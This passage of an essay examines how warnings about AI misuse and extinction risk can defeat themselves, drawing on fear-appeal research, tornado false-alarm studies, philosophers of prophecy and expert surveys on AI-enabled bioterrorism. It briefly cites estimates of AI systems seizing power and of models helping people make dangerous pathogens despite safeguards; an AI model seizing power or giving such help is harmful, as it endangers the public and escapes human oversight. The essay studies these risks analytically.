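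Nobody in the trial heard a higher figure than they already believed, so the claim that alarm makes some people reckless is an inference from what happened when alarm was reduced. Kerwin's model predicts that the effect works in both directions. Other reasons for caution are that the sexual behaviour was self-reported and that people with very high estimates differed from the rest, for example in being older. The pattern also came mainly from beliefs about how many people had HIV, although the interviewers had talked about how easily it spreads.

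Another trial in Malawi corrected excessive pessimism, this time about death in general. *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviors* reports that adults aged 45 and over who learned their real chances of survival took fewer sexual risks a year later. They did so mainly because they now expected people with HIV to live longer, which made potential partners riskier.

A fear appeal can easily backfire on a tenth of its audience without backfiring on average, so Kerwin's result is consistent with the finding that fear appeals rarely backfire. If the result carries over to AI, a forecast that extinction is practically certain might make people fatalistic, but a forecast of a 10 percent chance is unlikely to, since it leaves a 90 percent chance of survival worth protecting.

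### Tornado warnings

On average, 75 percent of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. Tornado warnings are good for studying whether false alarms make people stop listening, because they are frequent and it soon becomes clear which were wrong.

Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) compared tornadoes that struck between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings that no tornado followed. After controlling for other differences between the tornadoes and the places they hit, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and injuries 14 to 32 percent higher where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. Deaths are better evidence than answers to a questionnaire, but the study didn't observe whether people ignored the warnings. Tornadoes may also be harder to forecast in places where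 they are harder to survive, which could produce the same pattern.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, avoided that problem by controlling how many false alarms participants got. Each night, participants used a temperature forecast and a computer's advice to decide whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night cost much more. Groups that got more false alarms trusted the advice less and followed it less often. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that 354 people took part and that the effect was moderate. A small reduction in false alarms made little difference, while giving the probability of freezing improved people's decisions.

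Other researchers have found less evidence that false alarms make people ignore warnings. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether residents took protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and those who believed there were more false alarms were more likely, not less, to take shelter. An earlier survey found that the actual ratio did matter, even though residents had little idea what it was.

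False alarms probably make people slightly less likely to respond to later warnings in most places, and the effect may be much larger where the same alarm keeps going off by mistake. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes a town called Carnation where this happened with the evacuation alarm. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and waited, and eventually he found that "nobody's coming up". UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises that agencies can reduce scepticism by being transparent.

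Taking shelter doesn't stop a tornado, so when none arrives, the warning was certainly a false alarm. But when criminals don't carry out a predicted attack using AI, the warning may have been wrong or it may have prevented the attack. People who count both cases as false alarms will trust the forecaster less even after a warning that worked.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already causing harm. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". If the editors were right, a warning about extinction could make people care less about fraud and deepfakes.

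Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about catastrophic risks from AI draws people's attention away from its present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. Each group read five headlines on one topic, which was either catastrophic risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits, and a comparison group read none. Everyone then rated AI's capabilities, and in the later experiments they also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

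The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that was borderline significant after correction for multiple tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it slightly higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

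This is fairly good evidence that individuals can worry about both. It doesn't settle the editors' complaint, because a parliament that spends a month on extinction has a month less for deepfakes, even if its voters worry about both.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, have a different objection. They argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't relate extinction to their own lives. They report that concern rises when messages are about job losses, damaged relationships or mental health.

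This explanation fits the research on fear appeals. A message about extinction describes a terrible harm but usually gives the reader nothing effective to do about it. Raising concern about jobs doesn't necessarily lead people to act either, and a voter worried about unemployment may support policies that do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

The warnings of September 2026 came from people inside the AI companies, one of whom had resigned. An insider who gives up a good job is probably more convincing than a headline in an online experiment, so Hoes and Gilardi may have underestimated the effect such warnings can have. The recorded reactions came mostly from people who already had a stake in the subject, such as the heads of rival companies, campaigners and a presidential adviser, so they don't show whether the warnings changed the minds of people who weren't already worried.

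### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

In the fable, the boy shouts that a wolf is attacking the sheep, and the villagers can see at once that it isn't. Few warnings about AI can be checked that quickly. Some had dates that have passed, others have dates still to come, and many never had a date.

| Who expected what | By when | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, in 2014: a risk of "something seriously dangerous" | 2019, or 2024 at most | Too vague to mark |
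| Most respondents at a security conference: attackers will use AI | 2018 | No well-documented large-scale case until 2025 |
| Brundage and colleagues: four kinds of attack | February 2023 | All happened, some of them late |
| Politicians and journalists: a flood of election deepfakes | End of 2024 | No flood |
| Dario Amodei, in 2023: AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks, without safeguards | Mid-2026 | Companies added safeguards; in 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that a new model gave such help |
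| AI Futures Project: the scenario *AI 2027* | 2027 onwards | Not yet due |
| Evan Hubinger: more than a 10 percent chance of extinction | 2036 | Not yet due |

The accusation of raising a false alarm is strongest for GPT-2, since no wave of misuse followed when OpenAI released the full model. It is also fair for the election deepfakes, although many of the people who predicted them were politicians and journalists, not AI safety advocates. The security professionals correctly predicted the danger but got its date wrong.

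It is premature to call warnings of human extinction from AI false alarms. The best-known statement on the subject, which leading AI scientists and company heads signed in May 2023, called for making the risk a global priority but gave neither a date nor a probability. Critics can fairly complain that, without either, nobody could ever show that the warning had failed.

A forecast of a small probability isn't a false alarm just because the event doesn't happen. If someone gives ten separate warnings, each of a 10 percent chance of disaster, and the odds are exactly right, there is a 35 percent chance that none of the disasters happens. The public may then be unable to tell that person from someone who invented the danger.

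There is little sign so far that the public has stopped listening to warnings about AI. In polls by the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, and was still 50 percent in 2025. If people had tired of the warnings, the share would probably have fallen more clearly, though people were also using AI much more by then and may have been reacting to that. Nobody seems to have tested whether a failed prediction about deepfakes makes people less likely to believe one about biological weapons, and the tornado studies cover only repeated warnings about one kind of danger.

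### Governments and companies

Nearly all of this research is about individuals deciding whether to get vaccinated, have sex or take shelter. Preventing AI misuse is mostly up to companies that build models, firms that run other people's computers, and governments. These organisations employ specialists who understand probabilities. They also have competitors, lawyers and budgets, and whoever hears a warning often has to persuade several others before acting on it. We can infer very little about what a regulator will do from an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on individuals.

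In an experiment in Brazil, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) told a random selection of mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This raised the share of municipalities that used such letters by 10 percentage points. The result suggests that officials also respond to evidence that an action works, though good news about a cheap policy is very different from a warning about a disaster.

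The evidence on how people respond to warnings about AI misuse consists of individual cases. The American telephone regulator acted within three weeks of the fake Biden calls, and large hosting companies patched PHP quickly once a fix was available. But the September 2026 warnings had produced no law by early December, although several of the most powerful people in the industry supported them.

Organisations, much like individuals, seem to have acted fastest when the danger was specific and a remedy was ready. But these were also the easiest problems to solve. Installing a patch is much easier for a company than delaying its best model while its rivals carry on, and a better-written warning might not make the delay any easier. The cases also lack a comparison group of similar companies that heard no warning, so we can't tell from them how much difference the warnings made.

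Public alarm could still matter indirectly if frightened voters take political action and that action changes policy. The experiments on AI headlines cover only the fear. Someone who wants a company to install a safeguard may do better to show its security staff that the safeguard works than to frighten the public, at least when the company can already install it.

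## Should a forecast be judged by whether it causes preventive action?

If we judge forecasts of harm by accuracy alone, a forecaster who frightens people into preventing a disaster gets a bad mark, while one whom everybody ignores gets a good mark when the disaster comes. Several philosophers have argued that the mark should depend at least partly on what people do after hearing the forecast.

### The merit of being wrong

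The best-known version of this argument comes from the philosopher Hans Jonas, whose book *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) is about the duties that modern technology creates towards future generations. Jonas wrote that people prophesy doom to avert it, so it would be very unjust to mock them afterwards because things had not turned out so badly. He added, "To have been wrong may be their merit" (quoted in Dinneen, 2014, *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*).

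Jonas went further, arguing that gloomy predictions should take priority over hopeful ones because the effects of new technology reach further than anyone can foresee and may include the end of humanity. People naturally fear their own violent death but feel little about the fate of those not yet born, so he thought they had to cultivate fear for future people by imagining disasters. This "heuristics of fear", as he called it, was also meant to teach people what they value, since we usually know what we don't want sooner than what we do. An imagined disaster can serve this purpose even if it is very unlikely.

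Jonas's rule that the bad forecast takes priority applies only to threats to humanity, a limit that people who quote him often leave out. Dinneen explains that the rule rests on the principle that nobody may gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. That excludes bank fraud, power cuts and most AI misuse. Even among threats to humanity, a government that can afford to reduce only one can't use the rule to choose between them. It needs to know which is more likely.

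Brin, a physicist and science-fiction author, makes a similar case for novels and films in his 1999 essay *The Self-Preventing Prophecy*. He suggests that George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* helped prevent the tyranny it describes, because millions of readers resolved to resist anything like it. He also credits Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* with averting some environmental damage, and films such as *Dr. Strangelove* with making people more careful about accidental nuclear war. This is plausible, but he offers no evidence for it, only a rhetorical question about who could doubt it.

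Orwell's novel is a scenario, so the absence of Big Brother from Britain in 1984 should not count against it. Brin says he is more interested in possibilities than in likelihoods. His argument is much weaker for a numerical forecast, which somebody may use to decide how many hospital beds to buy. He also complains that nobody compiles lists of civilisation's narrow escapes. Such a list would be useful, but only alongside a list of warnings about dangers that never existed.

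### Noah's problem

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy has spent more than twenty years on the logic of Jonas's remark. His *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* retells a parable by the German philosopher Günther Anders, in which Noah is tired of predicting a flood that nobody takes seriously. He puts on sackcloth and ashes, as if in mourning, and a crowd gathers to ask who has died. Noah replies that they have died, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter knocks at his door and says, "Let me help you build an ark, so that it may become false."

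The carpenter acts because Noah has made the flood feel as real as something in the past. Dupuy thinks most warnings fail to do this. People had known about global warming for decades, but they did not believe what they knew. He also points out that people laugh at the doomsayer if the catastrophe doesn't come, and show him no gratitude and may even blame him if it does.

Ordinary warnings pose no logical puzzle because they are conditional. When the French traffic service Bison Futé announces jams, it is telling drivers what will happen if they don't change their plans. But a prophet claims to announce the one future that will happen. Dupuy (2020) concludes in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* that an effective prophet of doom has to be a false prophet, because his words prevent the future he announces. On Dupuy's reading of the Bible, Jonah ran away from his mission to avoid becoming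 a false prophet.

Dupuy calls it absurd to announce disaster as certain, though some French writers have credited him with that advice. He criticises the "collapsologists", who predict the collapse of industrial civilisation. One of them, the former environment minister Yves Cochet, wrote in 2019 that collapse was certain by about 2030 and that people could change its course only marginally. Dupuy objects that this discourages the people who might prevent collapse from acting, as does the cheerful belief that things always work out. He quotes the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who wrote in 1949 that anyone who considers war certain helps to bring it about, and that anyone who considers peace certain grows careless and drifts into war.

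His own solution starts from a self-consistent forecast, one that comes true after people react to it. For a catastrophe, the forecaster announces that it will not happen but keeps it visible in the background, like a dissenting opinion printed beneath a court's ruling. He gives the catastrophe a "weight" that should be as small as possible, and he insists that this weight is not a probability.

It is hard to see how a forecaster could use this. In the earlier example of an attack on a payment network, people who heard that the risk was close to zero took no precautions, and the actual risk was 30 percent. A catastrophe forecast as nearly impossible can motivate people only if they respond to how terrible it is and ignore how unlikely it is. An ordinary probability seems to achieve what Dupuy wants more simply. The self-consistent forecast of 24 percent was alarming enough to make people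 act, and it left them good reason to think acting would help.

Dupuy's other, more practical example is nuclear war. The world came very close to it dozens of times, and Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, concluded that luck had prevented it. Dupuy suggests that the near misses may have protected people by keeping them from becoming complacent. If so, a forecaster might do better to report real near misses than to predict certain disaster.

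### Judging a forecast as an action

Van Basshuysen (2023), in *Austinian model evaluation*, offers a more careful argument for taking a forecast's effects into account. The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that some sentences perform an action instead of describing something. A person who says "I promise" or "I apologize" is promising or apologizing. It makes no sense to ask whether the promise is true, but one can ask whether it succeeded. Austin called a successful utterance "happy" or "felicitous".

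Van Basshuysen thinks scientists use some models in the same way. Economists who design an auction mainly want to create a market that works well, rather than to predict what bidders will do, and they judge the design by how well the market works. He argues that if a model can be meant to change the world, it is reasonable to ask whether it succeeded. His examples include worst-case projections of an epidemic, which may persuade people to keep their distance and so prevent the worst case.

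In 2021, van Basshuysen and three colleagues defended COVID-19 models. Many models had predicted too many cases, partly because people changed their behaviour, and van Basshuysen and his colleagues thought this could count in the models' favour. They compared the modellers to a doctor who warns a patient about an unhealthy lifestyle. Nobody thinks the doctor is incompetent because she can't prove that the patient would otherwise have had a heart attack.

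Ortmann (2025), in *Performative Paternalism*, calls the doctor a particularly poor example. The doctor tells the patient that he will live longer if he lives more healthily, and this remains true whatever he does. Her conditional forecast is accurate, so there is no error for its good effects to excuse.

Van Basshuysen's standard also requires that the advice cause the result. Suppose a government wants a certain share of the population to get vaccinated. Modellers advise it to pay people, the government does so, and the target is met. But people would have got vaccinated anyway because they cared about their families. The modellers' prediction was correct, but their advice did not cause the result, so van Basshuysen calls this use of the model "unhappy". By the same reasoning, a forecaster deserves no credit for precautions that people would have taken without the forecast. Judging forecasts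 by the prevention they cause therefore requires estimating what people would have done without them, which is as hard as estimating whether the harm would have happened.

### Do flat predictions work better than warnings?

Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, gives forecasters who want to cause action a reason not to make their warnings conditional on inaction. A warning that disaster will follow "if no action is taken" is easy to ignore because everyone knows that somebody will probably do something about a serious danger. A prediction that disaster is likely, all things considered, doesn't give readers that reassurance.

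Schubert thinks this may be why people so often predict disasters when they could warn of them. In practice they switch between the two. In the cloned-voice example, a forecaster who does this takes the 80 percent chance of large thefts if banks keep their voice checks, drops the condition, and publishes 80 percent as the forecast. That is 20 percentage points above the all-things-considered figure, even before anyone reacts.

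He calls the result "sleepwalk bias", a tendency to predict that people will sleepwalk into a disaster they would in fact prevent. Besides the sliding, he thinks the bias arises because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. His examples include Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would fail to head off a revolution, predictions that resources would run out, and the year 2000 bug. He concludes that forecasts of disaster are too pessimistic on average, which gives some reason to worry less about threats to human survival. But he warns against doing less to prevent them, because an optimistic forecast can defeat itself too.

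Readers of the essay replied with disasters that people foresaw but failed to prevent. One cited the First World War, where the preceding crisis lasted more than a month, long enough for people to assume that diplomats would resolve it. Others added the Second World War, the collapse of major fisheries, and climate change. Schubert answered that he had never said people always respond to such threats, only that they do so more often than forecasters expect.

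Examples can't settle this question. As one reader noted, that would take a representative sample of predictions, which is hard to gather and which nobody seems to have gathered. People tend to remember the disasters that happened and the alarms that looked ridiculous afterwards. The forecasts of AIDS in Britain, of Ebola in Liberia and of mass attacks through PHP were too high, but the attacks that Brundage and colleagues expected in 2018 did happen, some later than expected. An older difficulty is that overestimating a danger and underestimating the response to it produce the same kind of error, so a sample would also have to show which mistake the forecasters had made.

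The claim that flat predictions move people more is also untested, and there is some evidence against it. Frightening messages work better when they include advice on what to do and assurance that it will help, and a flat prediction includes neither. Schubert is probably right that an all-things-considered figure is more alarming than a conditional one, but that doesn't show that alarmed readers will do anything useful.

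### Two forecasts that both caused action

In the earlier example, one theory about a danger puts the risk much higher than the other does. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion and precautions cost $2 billion. A forecaster who believes theory A announces a 30 percent risk, and the government takes the precautions.

| | If theory A is right | If theory B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without precautions | 30% | 1% |
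| Risk with precautions | 5% | 0.2% |
| Expected losses prevented | $25 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Cost of precautions | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Net result | Gain of $23 billion | Loss of $1.2 billion |
| Chance that no disaster follows | 95% | 99.8% |

If theory A is right, the forecaster has done the country an enormous service, but if theory B is right, the same forecast has wasted more than a billion dollars. The forecast caused the same preventive action either way, so anyone who judges it only by whether it caused action has to give it the same mark in both cases. The calm that follows is weak evidence about which theory was right, because calm is almost certain under either one.

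It seems that a forecast cannot be judged only by whether it causes preventive action. Such action is good when it prevents enough harm to outweigh its downsides, which depends on how large the danger was. Accuracy therefore matters even to someone who cares only about results.

The problem gets worse when there are several dangers. Suppose the government faces two, one that fits theory A and one that fits theory B, and can afford precautions against only one. With honest forecasts, it picks the larger danger and gains $23 billion. If both forecasters announce 30 percent because they want the government to protect the public, it can't tell which danger is larger and has to guess, so its average gain falls to $10.9 billion.

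The forecaster who believes theory B would do well under a sensible standard but badly under one that counts only action. If that forecaster persuades the government not to act, the country is $1.2 billion better off. Something similar happened before 2000, when tests showed that embedded chips would fail thousands of times less often than analysts had thought. Such findings save money that people can spend on real dangers.

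### May a forecaster exaggerate?

A forecaster who aims only to prevent attacks has an incentive to exaggerate, because higher forecasts prevent more attacks as long as people believe them. In the payment network example, announcing the correct forecast of 24 percent leaves a 24 percent chance of an attack, while announcing 100 percent cuts the chance to 5 percent.

Most supporters of judging forecasts by their effects refuse to go this far. Van Basshuysen considers a modeller who overstates the risk of a disease to get more people vaccinated. He calls this illegitimate even if society ends up better off, because the modeller is imposing personal values on the public without democratic authority. He was answering the philosophers Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard, who hold that influencing people is never a legitimate purpose for a model. They argue that building a model to produce frightening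 worst cases unfairly favours certain results when a society should be weighing costs against benefits. Van Basshuysen replies that the fault is the deception, not the wish to influence people.

Jonas was more tempted, and considered whether leaders in an ecological crisis might need what Plato called a "noble lie". He wrote that the good lie must serve if the truth is too hard to bear. But he also thought this might underestimate people, and called it "the better hope" that the grim truth could inspire them too. Dinneen reads the talk of lies and tyranny as a warning, meant to frighten readers into accepting limits while they still have a choice. This interpretation is generous, and it shows one difficulty with the method, which is that readers who know an author uses fear to persuade can't be sure which statements to take literally.

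Ortmann identifies four wrongs in steering people by forecast without telling them:

- The scientist pretends to describe the world while really trying to change it.
- The scientist takes over a job that belongs to politicians, who may say "we will win the war" because everyone knows what they are doing.
- The forecast misrepresents the danger.
- People may reasonably disagree about the goal, as they did about whether lockdowns were worth their cost.

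An openly labelled warning avoids the first of these, and it also avoids the third if its author does not exaggerate. A doctor or an auction designer who tries to change what people do commits none of them, because everyone knows the job involves doing so.

Ortmann also argues that steering is sometimes unavoidable. His example is experts who describe climate change as a "tragedy of the commons", in which every country gains by polluting whatever the others do. If governments believe this, they may give up on cooperation and make it true. Experts who notice the effect can keep using the model, say nothing, or switch to a more hopeful model that fits the evidence equally well. Each choice affects what governments do, and nobody can ask everyone's permission first, so he concludes that some steering must be justified.

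This is a good argument against pretending to be neutral, but it justifies very little exaggeration. In Ortmann's example, the evidence does not favor either model, and the experts have reason to think that the gloomy one leaves something out. They can choose the hopeful model without saying anything they believe to be false. A forecaster who believes a risk is 4 percent but announces 30 percent is saying something they believe to be false.

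The best defence of exaggeration is that people ignore small risks they ought to take seriously. Jonas borrowed Aristotle's advice to lean away from the fault we are most prone to, and most of us are prone to complacency. But the defence looks weaker if a government can calculate expected losses, because it will then act on the honest figure. In the example with two theories, the precautions are worth their cost if there is more than about a 5 percent chance that theory A is right. Suppose a forecaster puts that chance at 10 percent. The honest overall risk is then 3.9 percent, and precautions would reduce it to about 0.7 percent, preventing $3.2 billion in expected losses for $2 billion.

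A government that can't calculate the expected loss may need to hear an exaggerated risk before it acts, and in that case the exaggeration would save money once. But a government that believes the risk is 30 percent will also value the precautions at up to $25 billion. If a contractor offers them for $10 billion, the government will accept and lose nearly $7 billion on average. Once governments learn that forecasters inflate a 4 percent risk to 30 percent, they will read an honest forecast of 30 percent as about 4 percent. They will then refuse a $10 billion programme that would have prevented $25 billion in losses on average. People who defended inflated AIDS figures because of their good effects considered the initial benefit but ignored these later losses.

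### Who gains from the forecast?

Forecasters may also want action for their own reasons. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz calls predictions "power plays". *The New World*'s *When tech bros predict the future, boo loudly* applies this idea to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who told graduating students that AI would become part of their work and would benefit humanity. If the students believe this and prepare for it, the companies make money.

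Frightening predictions can serve the forecaster's interests. During the alarm over AI and human extinction in September 2026, Véliz advised readers to ask who was making a prediction, what evidence supported it, who would benefit if people believed it, and whether the forecaster stood to gain money or fame (*The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, 2026). She argues that most predictions contain "veiled orders". An executive may frighten people into giving him more power by promising to control the dangerous thing he is building. She also found it ridiculous that one word from an executive whose company was about to go public could change the whole world's conversation.

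These are good questions, and they matter more when forecasts are judged by whether they cause action. A company whose warning leads to rules that only large companies can afford to follow has caused preventive action. If the action proves the warning's success, nobody will check whether the danger justified the rules. But the question about evidence is more useful than the one about motives, because people with something to gain are sometimes right. Jacob Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic to warn about extinction, so financial interest is a poor explanation for his warning. Critics have interests too. Véliz, for example, has written a book on the subject.

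Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risks from AI, meaning risks to the survival or future of humanity. They found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of when AI would pass a catastrophic tipping point. They describe such forecasts as "highly performative", because talk of extinction attracts attention and makes every alternative look irresponsible. They also report critics' complaint that the subject diverts money and regulators' time from problems such as the power of large technology companies.

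Their finding is a reason to rate many of the papers poorly as forecasts, but it does not show that the danger is small, since a badly argued paper can have a true conclusion. The review also covers only papers that two academic databases listed by September 2024. Much of the field's work appears on blogs and in company reports, and models have improved a great deal since then. The finding does show why attention is a poor measure of quality. The President of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament in 2023. Her speech shows that the warning succeeded in getting attention, but it is not evidence of whether the people who wrote it had estimated the risk well.

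### Better ways to mark a warning

A forecast can be judged by at least three standards besides what happened and what people did. Three invented warnings show how these standards differ. Each gives a 30 percent risk of the $100 billion disaster. In the heeded warning, the figure is right and the government takes precautions. In the mistaken warning, the government also takes precautions, but the real risk is 1 percent. In the ignored warning, the figure is right and the government does nothing.

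| Standard | Heeded warning | Mistaken warning | Ignored warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it cause action? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Was it right about what would happen without action? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Expected value of the decision it changed | Gain of $23 billion | Loss of $1.2 billion | Nothing |
| Separate marks for forecast and publication | Good forecast, useful publication | Bad forecast, costly publication | Good forecast, publication that failed |

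If forecasts are judged by their accuracy about what would happen without preventive action, forecasters have no reason to exaggerate and are not penalised when people heed their warnings. Winsberg and Harvard favour a similar approach, in which scientists say what would happen under each policy and leave the choice to others. This standard is difficult to apply in practice because a heeded warning has to be judged from indirect evidence, such as what happened in places that did not prepare.

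Ortmann adds that publishing even a conditional forecast can make it out of date. Suppose an economist correctly says that a bank will collapse if 10 percent of its customers withdraw their money. When the forecast is repeated on television, other customers become nervous, and soon withdrawals by 5 percent are enough to start a run. Warnings about AI misuse could have a similar effect if they attract attackers, because the risk without safeguards would then be higher than before publication.

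An accurate forecast of what would happen without action also doesn't show whether acting would help. If precautions costing $2 billion reduced the risk only from 30 percent to 29 percent, they would prevent just $1 billion in expected losses. An accurate forecast could therefore still lead the government to make a bad decision.

Judging a forecast by the expected value of the decisions it improves takes this into account. This measure uses the best available estimate of the risk to compare what people decided with what they would have decided without the forecast. It also gives credit for accurate reassurance. Because it uses expected values, it doesn't reward luck. In the example of the ignored warning, there was a 70 percent chance that no disaster would follow, but a government that ignored it and was lucky did not make a good decision.

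But the ignored forecaster gets no credit by this measure, although the forecast was as good as the one that people heeded. Van Basshuysen argues in *Performative Power in Science* that a forecast's power to change what it describes depends on its reach, whether people accept it and how relevant it is to them. A famous forecaster has more of this power than an unknown one with the same evidence. A government can therefore sensibly use the value of improved decisions to choose which forecasting teams to fund, but it is a poor measure of how well someone understood a danger. The measure can also reward lying. A forecaster who inflates the 3.9 percent risk to 30 percent, and so persuades a reluctant government to spend $2 billion, gets credit for a gain of $1.2 billion.

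Judging a forecast separately from its publication deals with most of these problems. The forecast is judged by whether the forecaster reported an honest estimate and had good evidence for it at the time. Publication is judged by what the forecaster could reasonably expect people to do with the forecast. If the two are judged together, a good effect can excuse a bad estimate, or a good estimate can excuse careless publication. William Cohen's television warning about anthrax does poorly on publication, whatever one thinks of his facts, and the prediction of 100,000 AIDS deaths in Britain was a terrible forecast, even if it did some good. A forecaster who was ignored may have done everything possible, or may have told the newspapers and forgotten to tell the few engineers who could have fixed the problem.

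In 2021 van Basshuysen and his colleagues argued that people should take a model's effects into account when judging it afterwards, but that modellers should not aim at those effects when building it. Ortmann objects that modellers who can foresee the effects of their work would have to pretend that they can't, which could be disastrous if the effects are bad. He is right about publication, but his objection doesn't apply to the estimate itself. An economist who expects a forecast to start a bank run should think about that before announcing it on television. The economist can warn the regulator first, delay the broadcast or explain how deposits are insured, all without changing the figure.

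## How can a warning be written so that it can be acted on and checked?

A forecaster with an honest estimate still has to decide how to word it. The main proposal for preventable harms is to publish three figures where most forecasters publish one. For an attack on a payment network, they might be:

- Risk if nobody takes further precautions: 30 percent
- Risk if banks and regulators take the precautions that the warning names: 5 percent
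- Chance that they take them: 60 percent

To get the overall risk, the forecaster weights each risk by the chance that it will apply:

(0.60 × 5) + (0.40 × 30) = 3 + 12 = 15 percent

Publishing only the 15 percent would leave out most of what a reader needs, because very different situations produce the same figure.

| Situation | Risk without precautions | Risk with precautions | Chance of action | Overall risk |
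|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precautions work well | 30% | 5% | 60% | 15% |
| Precautions barely help | 16% | 14% | 50% | 15% |
| Danger is large, but action is likely | 55% | 5% | 80% | 15% |

A regulator who hears "15 percent" can't tell whether to act, or whether the figure is low only because everyone expects regulatory action. Sarma and colleagues make the same complaint about a bare forecast of 20 percent, and recommend building forecasts around conditional questions.

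As in the cloned-voice example, publishing the warning can change the chance of action, which also changes the overall figure. The estimate of the chance of action therefore needs a date.

Separating the figures can also show what people disagree about. Suppose two forecasters both put the risk at 30 percent without action and 5 percent with it, but one thinks there is a 90 percent chance of action and the other only 10 percent. They disagree only about politics, though their overall figures of 7.5 and 27.5 percent make it look as if they disagree about the danger. The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that hidden assumptions like these explain some of the wide disagreement about AI risk. It also says climate scientists worry that a forecast that allows for people's efforts will remove the alarm that motivates those efforts. Separate figures would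 let them publish the alarming number and the likely one together.

### Asking experts about safeguards

The best example for AI misuse is a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, about one precisely defined event, a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. Participants estimated the overall risk, then how it would change under various conditions.

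| Condition | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards are specific: AI companies keep the weights of their most advanced models private and stop users from getting round the models' restrictions, and major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar molecules to screen customers and orders. The experts think these measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the extra risk from AI.

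The 0.3 percent already includes a guess about whether AI would pass the virology test by early 2026. That guess was roughly a 20 percent chance or less, because with any higher chance, a 1.5 percent risk if AI passed would average out to more than 0.3 percent, even with no risk if it failed. This estimate is rough because a group's medians don't have to fit together as one person's figures should. Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but when the institute checked with the research group SecureBio, it found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

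The 0.3 percent estimate was therefore out of date almost immediately, but readers did not need a new survey to replace it. They could use the estimate for a world in which AI passes the test, though experts who were so wrong about when that would happen might want to revise that estimate too.

The institute's summary doesn't give the chance that companies and governments will adopt the safeguards, so a reader can't work out an overall risk. It also doesn't put a dollar value on the harm. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives one for attacks by individuals acting alone. It estimates that certain AI abilities might raise the yearly risk of such an attack causing an epidemic from 0.15 to 1 percent. That increase would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion in harm. A finance ministry can compare that figure with the cost of screening DNA orders.

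A much larger survey shows the effect of a vague condition. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous reasons and can revise their answers. The experts judged 24 risks in two futures. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices but add no new precautions against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address those risks.

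The experts put the chance that AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 at 21 percent under business as usual and 12 percent with mitigations. For a catastrophe caused by companies and countries racing each other, their estimates were about 17 and 7 percent. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

These figures are hard to act on because nobody knows which mitigations they refer to. Saeri and colleagues kept their description of the mitigations short because they feared that a specific budget would anchor people on a number they couldn't interpret. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies, and they can't tell whether the largest reductions reflect the most effective precautions or just the risks with the most room to fall. In 2030, people could still disagree about whether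 governments had been "pragmatic", whereas a participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's study could look up whether a screening law was in force.

Precautions also vary in degree, and a forecaster who estimates the risk only with and without them leaves out the half-measures that governments often choose. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Greenblatt estimates the risk that AI systems seize power at five levels of effort to prevent it, from 7 percent with the most effort to 75 percent with almost none.

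### The two endings of *AI 2027*

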